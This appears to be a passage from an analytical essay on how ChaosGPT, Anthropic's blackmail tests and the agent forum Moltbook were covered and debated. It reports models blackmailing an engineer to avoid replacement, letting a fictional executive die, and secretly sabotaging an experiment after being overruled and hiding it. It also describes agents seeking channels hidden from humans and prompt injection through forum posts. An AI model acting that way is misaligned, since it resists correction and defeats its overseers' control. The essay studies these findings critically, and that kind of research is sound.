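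A second video followed within a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, from April 12, quotes the program's new reasoning that destroying humanity might take resources it didn't have, so it would start with manipulation on Twitter while hiding its true intentions. The account then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic* reported that the plan also included a note to keep its methods legal.

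The account had 19 followers when Vice first wrote about it and about 2,600 five days later. In undated articles, IFLScience reported more than 7,000 followers and Dupré about 10,000. The first video had about 105,000 views when Inquirer Technology covered it on April 12, and Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends, recorded 119,000 in a week. An undated Outlook Business article, *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?*, gives 144,000.

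Gaining followers was the only part of the plan that progressed, and the news coverage probably helped more than the program's tweets did. Dupré guessed that most of the followers were there to watch.

### When readers learned about the user

On April 11, BGR, which had reported in 2017 that Facebook's engineers panicked, published *AI bot tweets out plan to 'eliminate' humanity* (Hawkins, 2023). The full headline adds that the bot's purpose was to save Earth, and the first paragraph says it tweeted a plan to take over the world. The second paragraph mentions a user, but only as the person who turned on continuous mode, which supposedly "triggered" the tweet. The fifth says vaguely that the user set the bot to complete its tasks, but the article never says plainly that the user wrote the goals.

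The next day the website Dataconomy published a much worse article, *Meet ChaosGPT* (Eliaçık, 2023). The headline calls the program "bent on world domination", and the first paragraph calls it malicious and hostile. The article says that the program's goals were "hard-coded" and that the user couldn't change them, but never mentions that the user had supplied them. It also suggests that someone who asked ChaosGPT for a poem might find that it had emptied their bank account.

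Inquirer Technology also used "wants" in its headline that day, but said in its first paragraph that an anonymous YouTuber had developed the bot. It later compared the program to a child told to clean a bedroom, and said the program had no motivations of its own. Of the four, only Vice hinted at a person in its headline, with the word "tasked". It said in its first paragraph that the program "hopes" to destroy humans but that there was not much to fear, and explained in its second that a user had set the goals.

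Readers of either of the last two articles would have learned the essential fact within two paragraphs, but those who read all of Eliaçık's would have come away believing the opposite.

Other outlets used passive phrasing that left out the user. Fox News began by saying that a bot "was recently tasked with destroying humanity", and found its "commitment to the objective" unsettling, though the program kept going because the user had switched on a mode that made it do so. IFLScience told readers that an AI was trying to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this", and listed the goals it "was given" without mentioning who gave them. The Indian broadcaster NDTV turned the anonymous user into "experts". Outlook Business described the user's settings but still treated it as unclear whether ChaosGPT really intended to conquer humanity.

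Some of these articles also credited the program with words that people had written. Fox News and NDTV reported that the bot had warned about continuous mode, but the warning was standard text from AutoGPT's developers. The environmental motive in BGR's headline closely matches the first goal the user gave the program, which described humanity as a threat to the planet.

The model mostly added ways to pursue its five goals. It came up with the weapons search, the Twitter campaign and the attempt to trick the helper. The attempted trick is the most interesting because none of the goals mentioned other AI programs, though the user had described the character as manipulative.

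### A warning about misuse, or a model following a script

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, but called it an example of the "unilateralist's curse". This is the problem that when many people can each do something alone, the most reckless of them determines whether it happens. If someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask it to cause that harm.

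A simple calculation shows why this worries people. Suppose n people have access to such a system, and each independently has a probability q of giving it a catastrophic goal. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious user is about 63% among a million users and more than 99.99% among ten million. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that users act independently, though real people copy one another. But the result doesn't depend on more than a handful of users being malicious.

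ChaosGPT, which appeared six days after Auto-GPT's release, is strong evidence that someone will tell an AI agent to destroy humanity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On AutoGPT* that however foolish an instruction is, someone will try it almost immediately. He thought this partly answered the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity, since people would tell it to. ChaosGPT is weaker evidence of how many people would do this if they thought the program might succeed. Its user may well have been joking, and someone who would run a harmless program as a joke might not run a dangerous one.

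The argument also depends on who controls the model. ChaosGPT sent its requests to OpenAI, which could have stopped it by closing the user's account. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an agent built on an open-source model couldn't be stopped this way. Blocking a reckless user becomes much harder once people can run a capable model on their own machines.

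Skeptics thought the video revealed more about the model's training data than about danger. Vice concluded that ChaosGPT's words echoed science fiction, social media and other human writing. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *ChaosGPT*, one user noticed that the program made the classic mistakes of a villain. The user explained that there is plenty of text about film and cartoon villains, while real villains seldom try to take over the entire world.

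This explanation fits ChaosGPT's tweets about domination, which it posted right after writing that it would conceal its intentions, because film villains also explain their plans out loud. It also fits the helper's refusal. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, as the helper did. If so, the same model acted as a villain or a pacifist depending on its instructions. Other reports said that ChaosGPT used GPT-4, in which case the two differed in model as well as instructions. Either way, a model with hostile goals and a harmless imitator would both have written something like this on request, so the likelihood ratio for hostile goals is close to 1.

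But the source of a model's words doesn't show what its actions could do. ChaosGPT ran real Google searches, and a more capable model following the same script could have taken more harmful steps. A user in the OpenAI thread thought ChaosGPT was closer to a troll than a hacker and doubted that such agents were more advanced than a skilled hacker, "at least not yet".

The two readings are compatible, since a person can misuse a program that is only following a script, but they support different reactions. The LessWrong poster wrote that reading ChaosGPT's "thoughts" had made them viscerally afraid of being destroyed by AI for the first time. A commenter who watched the video became less worried because the planning was "laughably bad" and even worse than expected. The commenter was reacting to ChaosGPT's competence, which was new information about AI, unlike the purpose that had frightened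 the poster. In the OpenAI thread, another user said that ChaosGPT had changed their mind in favor of the proposed six-month pause in AI development.

AI theorists had for years discussed a different fear, in which an AI with an innocent goal, such as making paperclips, destroys people as a side effect. Neither reading addresses this fear, and ChaosGPT couldn't test it because its user supplied the destructive goal at the start. In the LessWrong discussion, the post's author agreed that a better demonstration would be an agent that came to pursue humanity's destruction while working toward some other goal.

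### From a possible joke to a jailbreak

ChaosGPT soon became a standard example in papers on AI risk. In June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* used it to illustrate how people might deliberately release dangerous agents. The paper called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it couldn't make good long-term plans, hack computers or spread. The paper also said the project had "bypassed the AI's safety filters".

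That claim reappeared in other papers. In August, *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) described ChaosGPT as a "jailbroken version", meaning that someone had bypassed the model's safety training. The paper then immediately discussed WormGPT and FraudGPT, tools for email scams and phishing. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) said that ChaosGPT had "circumvented AI's safety barriers", in a passage whose heading echoes the June paper's "Unleashing AI Agents".

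The early accounts of the video give little support to this. The user filled in AutoGPT's ordinary settings, and the model followed them. That might count as a jailbreak in a loose sense, because asking a model to play a character is a common way around its safety training. A reader of the three papers would assume that the safeguards had failed, but the only refusal the early accounts describe came from the helper, and ChaosGPT did not overcome it.

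*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) was more careful, saying that ChaosGPT was perhaps a joke and tracing the power-seeking behavior to the user. It still called that behavior misaligned, which is debatable, since the program was trying to do exactly what its user had asked and the failure was in the harm this would have done to everyone else.

In the policy debate, the argument about a single malicious person spread more widely than the story of ChaosGPT itself. Bengio made that argument in his Senate testimony, using AutoGPT as his example. No law or official action appears to have resulted from ChaosGPT. Several articles about it, including those by Fox News and The Quint, ended with the open letter calling for a pause, but the letter came out in March, before the ChaosGPT video. The only sanction seems to have come from a private company, Twitter, which banned the account according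 to a user in the OpenAI thread.

One commenter on the LessWrong post thought ChaosGPT's creator should be prosecuted. Another predicted that governments would act only after something bad had happened, and that any politician who tried sooner would be mocked on late-night television. The post's author thought that releasing a truly dangerous agent was almost certainly already a crime, like rolling a boulder down a hill towards people. On that view, ChaosGPT's creator was unlikely to be prosecuted, because the program had endangered nobody.

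## Anthropic's blackmail test, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a more troubling result than ChaosGPT, whose user had given it a destructive goal. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 ordinary office duties in a simulated company, and the model did harm that nobody had asked for. It threatened to expose an engineer's affair unless the engineer dropped a plan to replace it. The story made headlines within a day, and a month later members of Congress were asking Anthropic's head of policy about it. The model resorted to blackmail in most runs, but the headlines seldom mentioned that Anthropic had deliberately left it no other way to avoid replacement.

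### The test in the system card

Anthropic described the test in three paragraphs of the Claude Opus 4 system card, a long safety report released with the model on May 22. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and others implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before starting work, researchers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

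The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Earlier Claude models did so less often.

The model blackmailed the engineer 84% of the time in a scenario where its only other option was to accept being replaced. According to Anthropic, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers designed the scenario to rule those out.

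The model could still have given up, though, which is what anyone running an office agent would want. An employee who can't save a job by pleading has no excuse for blackmailing the boss. The test's design helps explain the high blackmail rate, but it doesn't make the model's choice acceptable.

In its wider assessment, Anthropic found such behavior hard to elicit and easy to spot, since the model reasoned about it openly, and saw no sign that it affected more ordinary work. Anthropic concluded that the model's problems did not amount to a major new risk, but noted that a more capable model with more powerful tools might increase risk somewhat.

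### Sixteen models

In June Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison noted in a blog post of the same name that the researchers had tested 16 models to show that the problem wasn't unique to Claude. In one version of the test, the agent managed a company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. An executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. In a message quoted in heise's *Study*, the agent threatened to send details of Kyle's affair to the board and offered to keep quiet if he canceled the deletion.

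Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, some models let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

The researchers also varied the threat. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* reports a blackmail rate of 86% for Claude when it faced replacement but no other threat, and says no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed all threats. Discovering a secret was therefore not enough to prompt blackmail. In some runs without blackmail, the models revealed the affair. Claude once emailed Kyle's wife about it and made the message look like an automated alert, and Gemini once told the whole company.

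Another finding made the study harder to dismiss as make-believe. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 first decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests will understate the danger. But the researchers could sort the runs only by what the model wrote, which may not reflect what drove its behavior. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

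### What the headlines left out

Most news reports made it clear that the company was fictional, but the model's lack of other options was much easier to miss. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, could have described a real engineer, though the summary below it mentioned a "fictional test". Readers had to continue into the Fortune article to learn that the model had been "denied ethical options". The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also mentioned this restriction only after the headline and opening.

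Readers who know that the scenario was fictional, but not that it restricted the model's options, will probably assume that the model had many ways to respond and immediately chose blackmail. Anthropic had reported that the model could only blackmail or accept being replaced, and that it preferred ethical ways to avoid replacement when it had more options.

News coverage also presented the test's figures misleadingly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline without the test conditions. In AI research a rollout is one run of a scenario, but most people know the word as the release of a product. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported that "96% of top AI models" had chosen blackmail. The figure was the share of runs in which particular models did so, and could not have been a share of the 16 models, since 96% of 16 is 15.4.

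Other reports failed to mention at crucial points that the scenario was fictional. NDTV wrote that Claude Opus 4 had "blackmailed developers", as if it had happened to Anthropic's own staff. Fox 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, also didn't mention a simulation, although the article described the scenarios as fictional.

One of the more careful judgments came from OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database that tracks harm from AI. It classified the May coverage as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the harm was plausible but hadn't happened.

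### Criticism from the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed soon after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all of his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

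Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had made blackmail the convenient choice in the test. Anthropic acknowledged in the study's supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test therefore showed that the models were capable of blackmail, but revealed little about how readily they would resort to it in a less contrived setting.

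This criticism is persuasive. The most useful test would have compared blackmail rates in the restricted scenario and in an otherwise identical one where the model could also send a plea. The system card described the preference for pleas but did not quantify it. Readers would have drawn a very different conclusion if the rate had fallen from 84% to 1% than if it had fallen to 60%.

Other criticisms in the paper fit the blackmail test less well. Summerfield and colleagues complained that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal. They cited a well-known case in which GPT-4 lied to a worker on the job site TaskRabbit, after a researcher had suggested using the site and had browsed the web for the model. The blackmail results came from repeated runs on many models. Summerfield and colleagues also faulted many studies for weak controls. Controls are comparison conditions that could rule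 out a more mundane explanation. As an example, they suggested testing whether a model wavers in the same way between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. The June study included a comparison without threats, but not one that gave the model more options. The critics acknowledged that not every complaint applied to every paper.

They also objected to the statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They wrote that a good actor can play a gangster convincingly without anyone concluding that the actor would break a rival's kneecaps. The analogy is a useful warning against inferring motives from behavior but, as with ChaosGPT, it doesn't settle how much harm an agent could do.

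Defenders of such tests reply that a stress test exists to find failures, not to estimate how often they happen. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by a team that included Anthropic researchers, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) called their results "early warning signs" and urged caution about their rates because they had deliberately searched for interesting failures. Summerfield and colleagues, responding earlier to a version of this argument, agreed that single cases can reveal worst-case risks but wrote that researchers can't judge the size of a risk without measuring how likely and repeatable the behavior is. They also warned that lowering the standard of evidence because the stakes are high invites groupthink.

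Both sides have a point, because the test measures only one of the quantities that determine the risk. Suppose agents carry out N tasks a year, a fraction f of which put the agent in a situation like the one in the test, and the agent resorts to blackmail in a fraction r of those. The expected number of attempts is

N × f × r.

With 100 million tasks a year and a blackmail rate of 96% in situations like the test (r = 0.96), there would be 96 attempts a year if one task in a million resembled the test, but about one every ten years if one in a billion did. The task count and both frequencies are invented. Anthropic measured r under one set of conditions, and its tests provided no information about f, the share of tasks that resemble the test.

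A commentary on the legal site Lawfare went beyond the evidence in the other direction. It cited the results as support for long-standing warnings that capable AI systems will "by default" use every strategy that might succeed, including crimes. The system card supports the narrower claim that Claude Opus 4 would often use blackmail when its preferred strategies were unavailable.

### The House hearing

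Anthropic itself brought the test to Congress. On June 25, 2025, Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, testified at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He described the test in his opening statement, before any member had mentioned it.

Clark said that the company was fictional, that Anthropic had produced the behavior in "an extreme experimental situation", and that nobody had yet seen it in the real world. He also said that models from every major AI developer behaved similarly when tested. He did not say how often the behavior occurred, or that the model could only choose between blackmail and replacement. The written version, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), also omits this restriction. The word "extreme" hints at it, but a legislator could easily have taken the word to mean only that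 the threat to the model was severe.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the deadlier scenario. He said Anthropic had created an AI named Alex and told it that "a human being named Kyle" wanted to replace it, and Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that Anthropic puts models in edge cases, where they sometimes take actions the company then needs to study. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark said, "Correct." Krishnamoorthi had called it an experiment, but neither of them mentioned that Kyle was fictional or how many models had let him die.

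Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, described the test broadly correctly but confused some details. He seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, and said it had tried to avoid shutdown "despite clear instructions to the contrary". That description sounds more like a separate 2025 experiment, in which models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. But he stressed that the episode was an experiment, and he noticed, as most coverage had not, that the model made no apparent effort to check whether the damaging information was true. He then asked whether he should worry that his computer might use his banking data against him.

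Clark answered, "You shouldn't be worried". His reason was that AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly with government partners. He said the more serious risk lay in Chinese models, where the public might never learn of such behavior. Dunn asked whether an AI could behave well for months and then change. Dunn said "I am not sure I feel a lot better" after Clark confirmed that developers can build such "sleeper agents" and that they are very hard to detect.

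Dunn's doubt was reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, supported the call for more published research but pointed out that it didn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark could have given a better answer by telling Dunn that the model usually pleaded its case instead when it could, and that the researchers had removed that option. Later in the hearing, Clark spoke of an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you", but the model had done so in most runs of the test, and a listener had no way to reconcile the two.

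Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated the hearing as a sign that Congress had begun to take advanced AI seriously, and cited Dunn's question as part of the evidence. Besides the blackmail test, that discussion covered superintelligence and the race with China. It's hard to find any measure that resulted from the test. Before Clark testified, Krishnamoorthi had announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill that he and the chairman introduced that day concerned the federal government's use of Chinese and Russian AI.

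Clark used the test to argue that Congress should fund federal testing of AI models, including for behavior like the blackmail, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early to decide because the tests didn't exist yet. The voluntary agreements at the time covered tests of whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction and some forms of cyberattack.

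### Later models

In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completed the original test without blackmailing anyone. The results cover only Anthropic's models.

A perfect score might mean that a model has become safer, or only that it has learned to pass this particular test. Anthropic found evidence of the latter in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on similar scenarios had brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

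Other training methods worked better. In one experiment, examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Those conversations are very different from the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to real work.

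Anthropic concluded that the behavior came mostly from the model's initial training on text, and that later safety training, mainly on chats without tools, had failed to remove it. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes a company post in which Anthropic blamed internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. A GB News article by Siddell (2026), *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, presented this as an AI corrupted by science fiction, and its headline still referred to the victim as a "human user" a year after the test. heise's description of the problem as "now considered solved" was also too strong, because Anthropic wrote that its methods could not yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

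Lynch and colleagues found different failures when they tested 14 newer models from six developers in the summer of 2026. In one simulation, a research agent had to run an experiment at an AI company after its objections had been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Ten of the twelve models in this simulation never interfered secretly, but a model that does so 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of never doing it in 20 runs.

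Unlike Claude Opus 4, Gemini didn't seem to behave better when it suspected a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but they don't support the idea that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

Clark's assurance that nobody had seen such behavior in the real world also became outdated. Lynch and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting its code. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems.

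## Moltbook, 2026: the launch, the headlines and the first reactions

Matt Schlicht, who runs a company that sells AI tools to online stores, opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It was a public forum where, in theory, only AI agents could post. Thousands of people connected agents that they had set up however they liked, so nobody had a record of all the agents' instructions. In the blackmail test, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers had written the instructions themselves. By the weekend after the launch, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and asking for somewhere to talk in private, and Elon Musk had agreed with a cryptocurrency executive that the singularity, the theorized point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours, had arrived.

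### How the site worked

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, reports that Schlicht wanted to give his own agent a more ambitious purpose than answering emails, so he had it build Moltbook to his instructions. On the site, which looked like Reddit, agents posted in topic forums called "submolts", commented and voted, while people could only read.

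To sign an agent up, its owner sent it one message with a link to a page of instructions, as Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The agent saved the instructions, registered an account and sent back a link for claiming it, and the owner confirmed ownership with a tweet. The instructions also added a task to the agent's "heartbeat", a list that OpenClaw runs through at intervals. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a fresh page of instructions from Moltbook and follow them.

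An agent returned to Moltbook because its owner had approved a scheduled task. The model could then choose what to write, unless the owner had already told it. Through the same arrangement, whoever controlled the website could send new instructions to every agent on it, which worried Willison more than anything the agents posted.

The agent counts in this timeline are the site's own, except for the 150,000, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave in a post late on January 30. Willison's screenshot shows the lower count for that day, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* gives the count for February 2.

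| Date (2026) | Event | Registered agents |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Schlicht opens the site | |
| January 30 | Karpathy's posts spread; the MOLT token starts trading | 32,912, later about 150,000 |
| January 31 | First reports of an exposed database | |
| February 2 | Security firm Wiz publishes its findings; MOLT crashes | 1.5 million |
| Mid-February | Moltbook adds a puzzle meant to keep people from posting | |
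| March 10 | Meta announces that it is buying the site | |
| April 29 | | 2,888,068 (204,940 human-verified) |
| June 6 | | 2,895,874 (206,839 human-verified) |

The early totals are a poor guide to how many agents were taking part, because one person could register a huge number of them. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents. Reporters should have doubted the totals even from the site's own numbers. Platformer counted about 124,000 posts on February 2, so even if each had come from a different agent, more than 90% of the agents would never have started a thread.

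### The posts that spread

Crustafarianism was a lobster-themed religion with five tenets, a scripture called the Book of Molt and its own website. Its first tenet, "Memory is sacred", can be read as a joke about programs that keep their memory in text files. There was also a manifesto against humans. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Bonus* (2026) quotes a passage from it that ends "We are not tools. We are the new gods."

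Requests for privacy probably caused the most alarm. One post called for channels that nobody could read, "not the server, not even the humans", unless the agents chose to share. Another complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and agents responded by proposing their own language.

Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* found that the most-upvoted post on the site was an account of an ordinary coding job. Willison also found useful technical advice there, including a guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. People who knew Moltbook only from screenshots on X (formerly Twitter) saw the posts that other people chose to share, not the ones the agents had voted for.

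Platformer reported that several viral posts about private communication appeared to be promoting commercial services, and that other popular screenshots were fake. Lichtenberg raised the possibility that the whole site was guerrilla marketing, because Schlicht's company, Octane AI, sells AI agents. However, Schlicht does seem to have been surprised by his sudden fame.

The most obvious financial interest was MOLT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend). Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported on January 31 that its price had risen more than 1,800% in 24 hours. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had helped by following Moltbook's account on X. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reported that over $100 million of MOLT was traded in its first day and that its market value peaked at $93 million. By February 3, its market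 value had fallen 72% to $25.7 million.

DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reported that the official account of Base, the Coinbase network that carried the MOLT token, had posted about the token's debut, and that the billionaire Justin Sun appeared to support it. Neither DL News nor The Defiant could confirm that Moltbook's team had created the token. Anyone holding MOLT that weekend stood to gain from another startling screenshot, real or fake. That gave holders a motive to fake posts, but it doesn't prove that they faked any particular one.

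### Alarm, amusement, skepticism and security warnings

Axios published an early, alarmed article on January 31. It told readers to imagine waking up to find that their agent had acquired a voice and was comparing notes about them with other agents. "It's not science fiction", the article said, and the site was "freaking out some of the smartest names in AI". A "reality check" further down said that people had built and directed these agents, and that Moltbook didn't prove that AI had become superintelligent.

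Some coverage treated the same posts as comedy. On February 1, Semafor's *AI agents are talking to one another on their own platform* (2026) quoted an editor at The Information who thought the agents were behaving like human Reddit users: "In other words, they're acting like weirdos."

On February 2, Platformer took a more skeptical view. It listed the fakes and called the site a Rorschach test, an inkblot test in which what people see reflects their own thinking. But it argued that agents had written much of the content, partly because the blogger Scott Alexander had connected his own agent to the site and got similar posts.

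The security warnings were about what the agents could do to their owners. 404 Media reported on January 31 that an exposed database would let anyone take control of agents on the site. Two days later, Roytburg (2026) explained in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that someone could hide instructions in a post and have other people's agents carry them out. This kind of coverage held up best, and it did not depend on whether agents were plotting.

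Editors also gave the same article very different headlines. On February 6 Fortune published Huamani's article for the Associated Press under a headline in which agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". FOX 21, a local station, ran the same text as *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*. People who saw only one of these headlines would have formed nearly opposite ideas of what had happened. Fortune's was a bad summary of the article, which included the subheading "Skynet is not here, experts say".

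Within three days of the launch, Fortune had raised doubts about who wrote the posts. On January 31, Ma (2026) wrote in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* that people, or bots they had prompted, might have written some of the most sensational posts. The caveat came after the paragraph about agents conspiring to go rogue. On February 2, another Fortune (2026) article, built around a remark by Musk, repeated both the conspiracy worry and the caveat almost word for word.

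Fortune did not open a story with the doubts until February 2, five days after the launch. Roytburg began by calling the site "mostly just a hall of mirrors" and cited Wiz's finding that people were running fleets of bots. Her claim that the vast majority of agents were "not autonomous at all" went too far, because someone can own 88 agents without writing their posts. Still, the press did better than it had with Facebook's chatbots in 2017, because the caveats appeared on the same weekend as the alarm, often in the same article. The problems were mostly in the headlines and the order of the paragraphs.

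### Karpathy's two posts

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did more than most to make Moltbook famous. On Friday, January 30, he called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI improves extremely fast. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake.

Late that same day he posted again, calling the site "a dumpster fire" and saying he did not recommend that people run the software. He had tried it only on an isolated system and wrote that "even then I was scared". Futurism noted his admission that he might have been "overhyping" the site. He still called a network of 150,000 capable agents, each with its own tools and data, "simply unprecedented". He wasn't sure that a coordinated Skynet was coming, but he was sure about the "computer security nightmare".

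News stories tended to use the half of this post that suited them. Roytburg quoted the warnings, Ma gave more space to the claim that the network was unprecedented, and Huamani wrote that Karpathy had "later backtracked his enthusiasm". Huamani's account is only partly right, because Karpathy gave up on the content within hours but still thought the network's scale mattered.

When Bill Lee of the cryptocurrency firm BitGo posted "We're in the singularity", Musk replied "Yeah". He then called Moltbook the "very early stages of the singularity", without offering any evidence beyond the site. In early February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Altman wasn't a neutral judge, because OpenAI hired Steinberger that month. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had told Congress about the blackmail test, wrote on February 2 that Moltbook was the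 first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was more consistent than most. Ma quotes his early warning that Moltbook was creating "a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs", which would make it hard to separate role-play from anything real. On February 4 he told NPR, in a story carried by WYSU (2026), that many agents really were connecting with one another. He didn't think the threatening posts reflected the agents' intentions, because models learn from Reddit and science fiction and "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit".

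Mollick's point about shared fiction weakens the posts as evidence. An agent that reads a thread about revolt will probably continue the story, so a hundred rebellious replies are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Columbia professor David Holtz doubted that the agents were conversing much at all. He estimated that 93.5% of their comments got no reply, Lichtenberg reports. If he is right, much of a conspiracy seems unlikely, though agents could have read one another's posts without answering.

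### Slop from more powerful agents

Willison's view was easy to misquote. In the title of his January 30 post, he called Moltbook "the most interesting place on the internet right now", but in the same post he wrote that much of the site was "the expected science fiction slop" and that he hadn't been brave enough to install OpenClaw. Lichtenberg put him first among people who saw "the dawn of a new era", then quoted him again a paragraph later among those who saw a warning.

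Willison was blunter when he spoke to The New York Times for an article published on February 2. "Most of it is complete slop", he said, in a passage he reproduced in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*. He said one bot would wonder whether it was conscious, and others would reply by playing out scenes from their training data. When the newspaper asked him to check a line describing him as "intrigued" by this, he had it changed to "entertained" because he had seen bots do it before.

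In the same interview, he said that agents had become significantly more powerful over the past few months. This is consistent with his view that the agents wrote slop, because their power showed in what they did for their owners. In his January post, Willison pointed to an agent that had helped buy a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Another had received a voice message, converted the file, found a key to OpenAI's paid transcription service and used it to get the text. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and nobody counted the failures, as with AutoGPT in 2023. But an agent that can find and use a credential is more capable than one that forgets it has already searched for share prices, and much more dangerous if someone tricks it.

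The Center for AI Safety, which had written a careful account of AutoGPT three years earlier, was more worried by the posts themselves. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #68* listed the calls for an agent-only language and encrypted channels, and a post in which an agent worked out what it would need to survive without its owner, starting with money. The Center found these troubling because they matched old fears about AI systems coordinating and evading human monitoring. It called the results "a harbinger" and argued that watching agents interact can show more clearly what each is inclined to do.

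The newsletter's headline was "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", but its text acknowledged that it wasn't always clear whether a post came from an agent, a prankster or a person's prompt. Its most dramatic example was an agent with the goal of saving the environment that spammed other agents with advice and "allegedly" locked its owner out of every account until the owner unplugged it. The newsletter gave no convincing evidence that this had happened, and a reader asked in the comments whether there was any.

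The posts' resemblance to old fears about AI adds little evidence, because a model imitating science fiction would write the same things, as with ChaosGPT. The Center made a stronger point when it wrote that Moltbook showed how easily a society of AI systems could arise without strong human control. That point depends on how people had set up the agents and what they let them do, so it would hold whatever the agents discussed.

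### Meta buys the site

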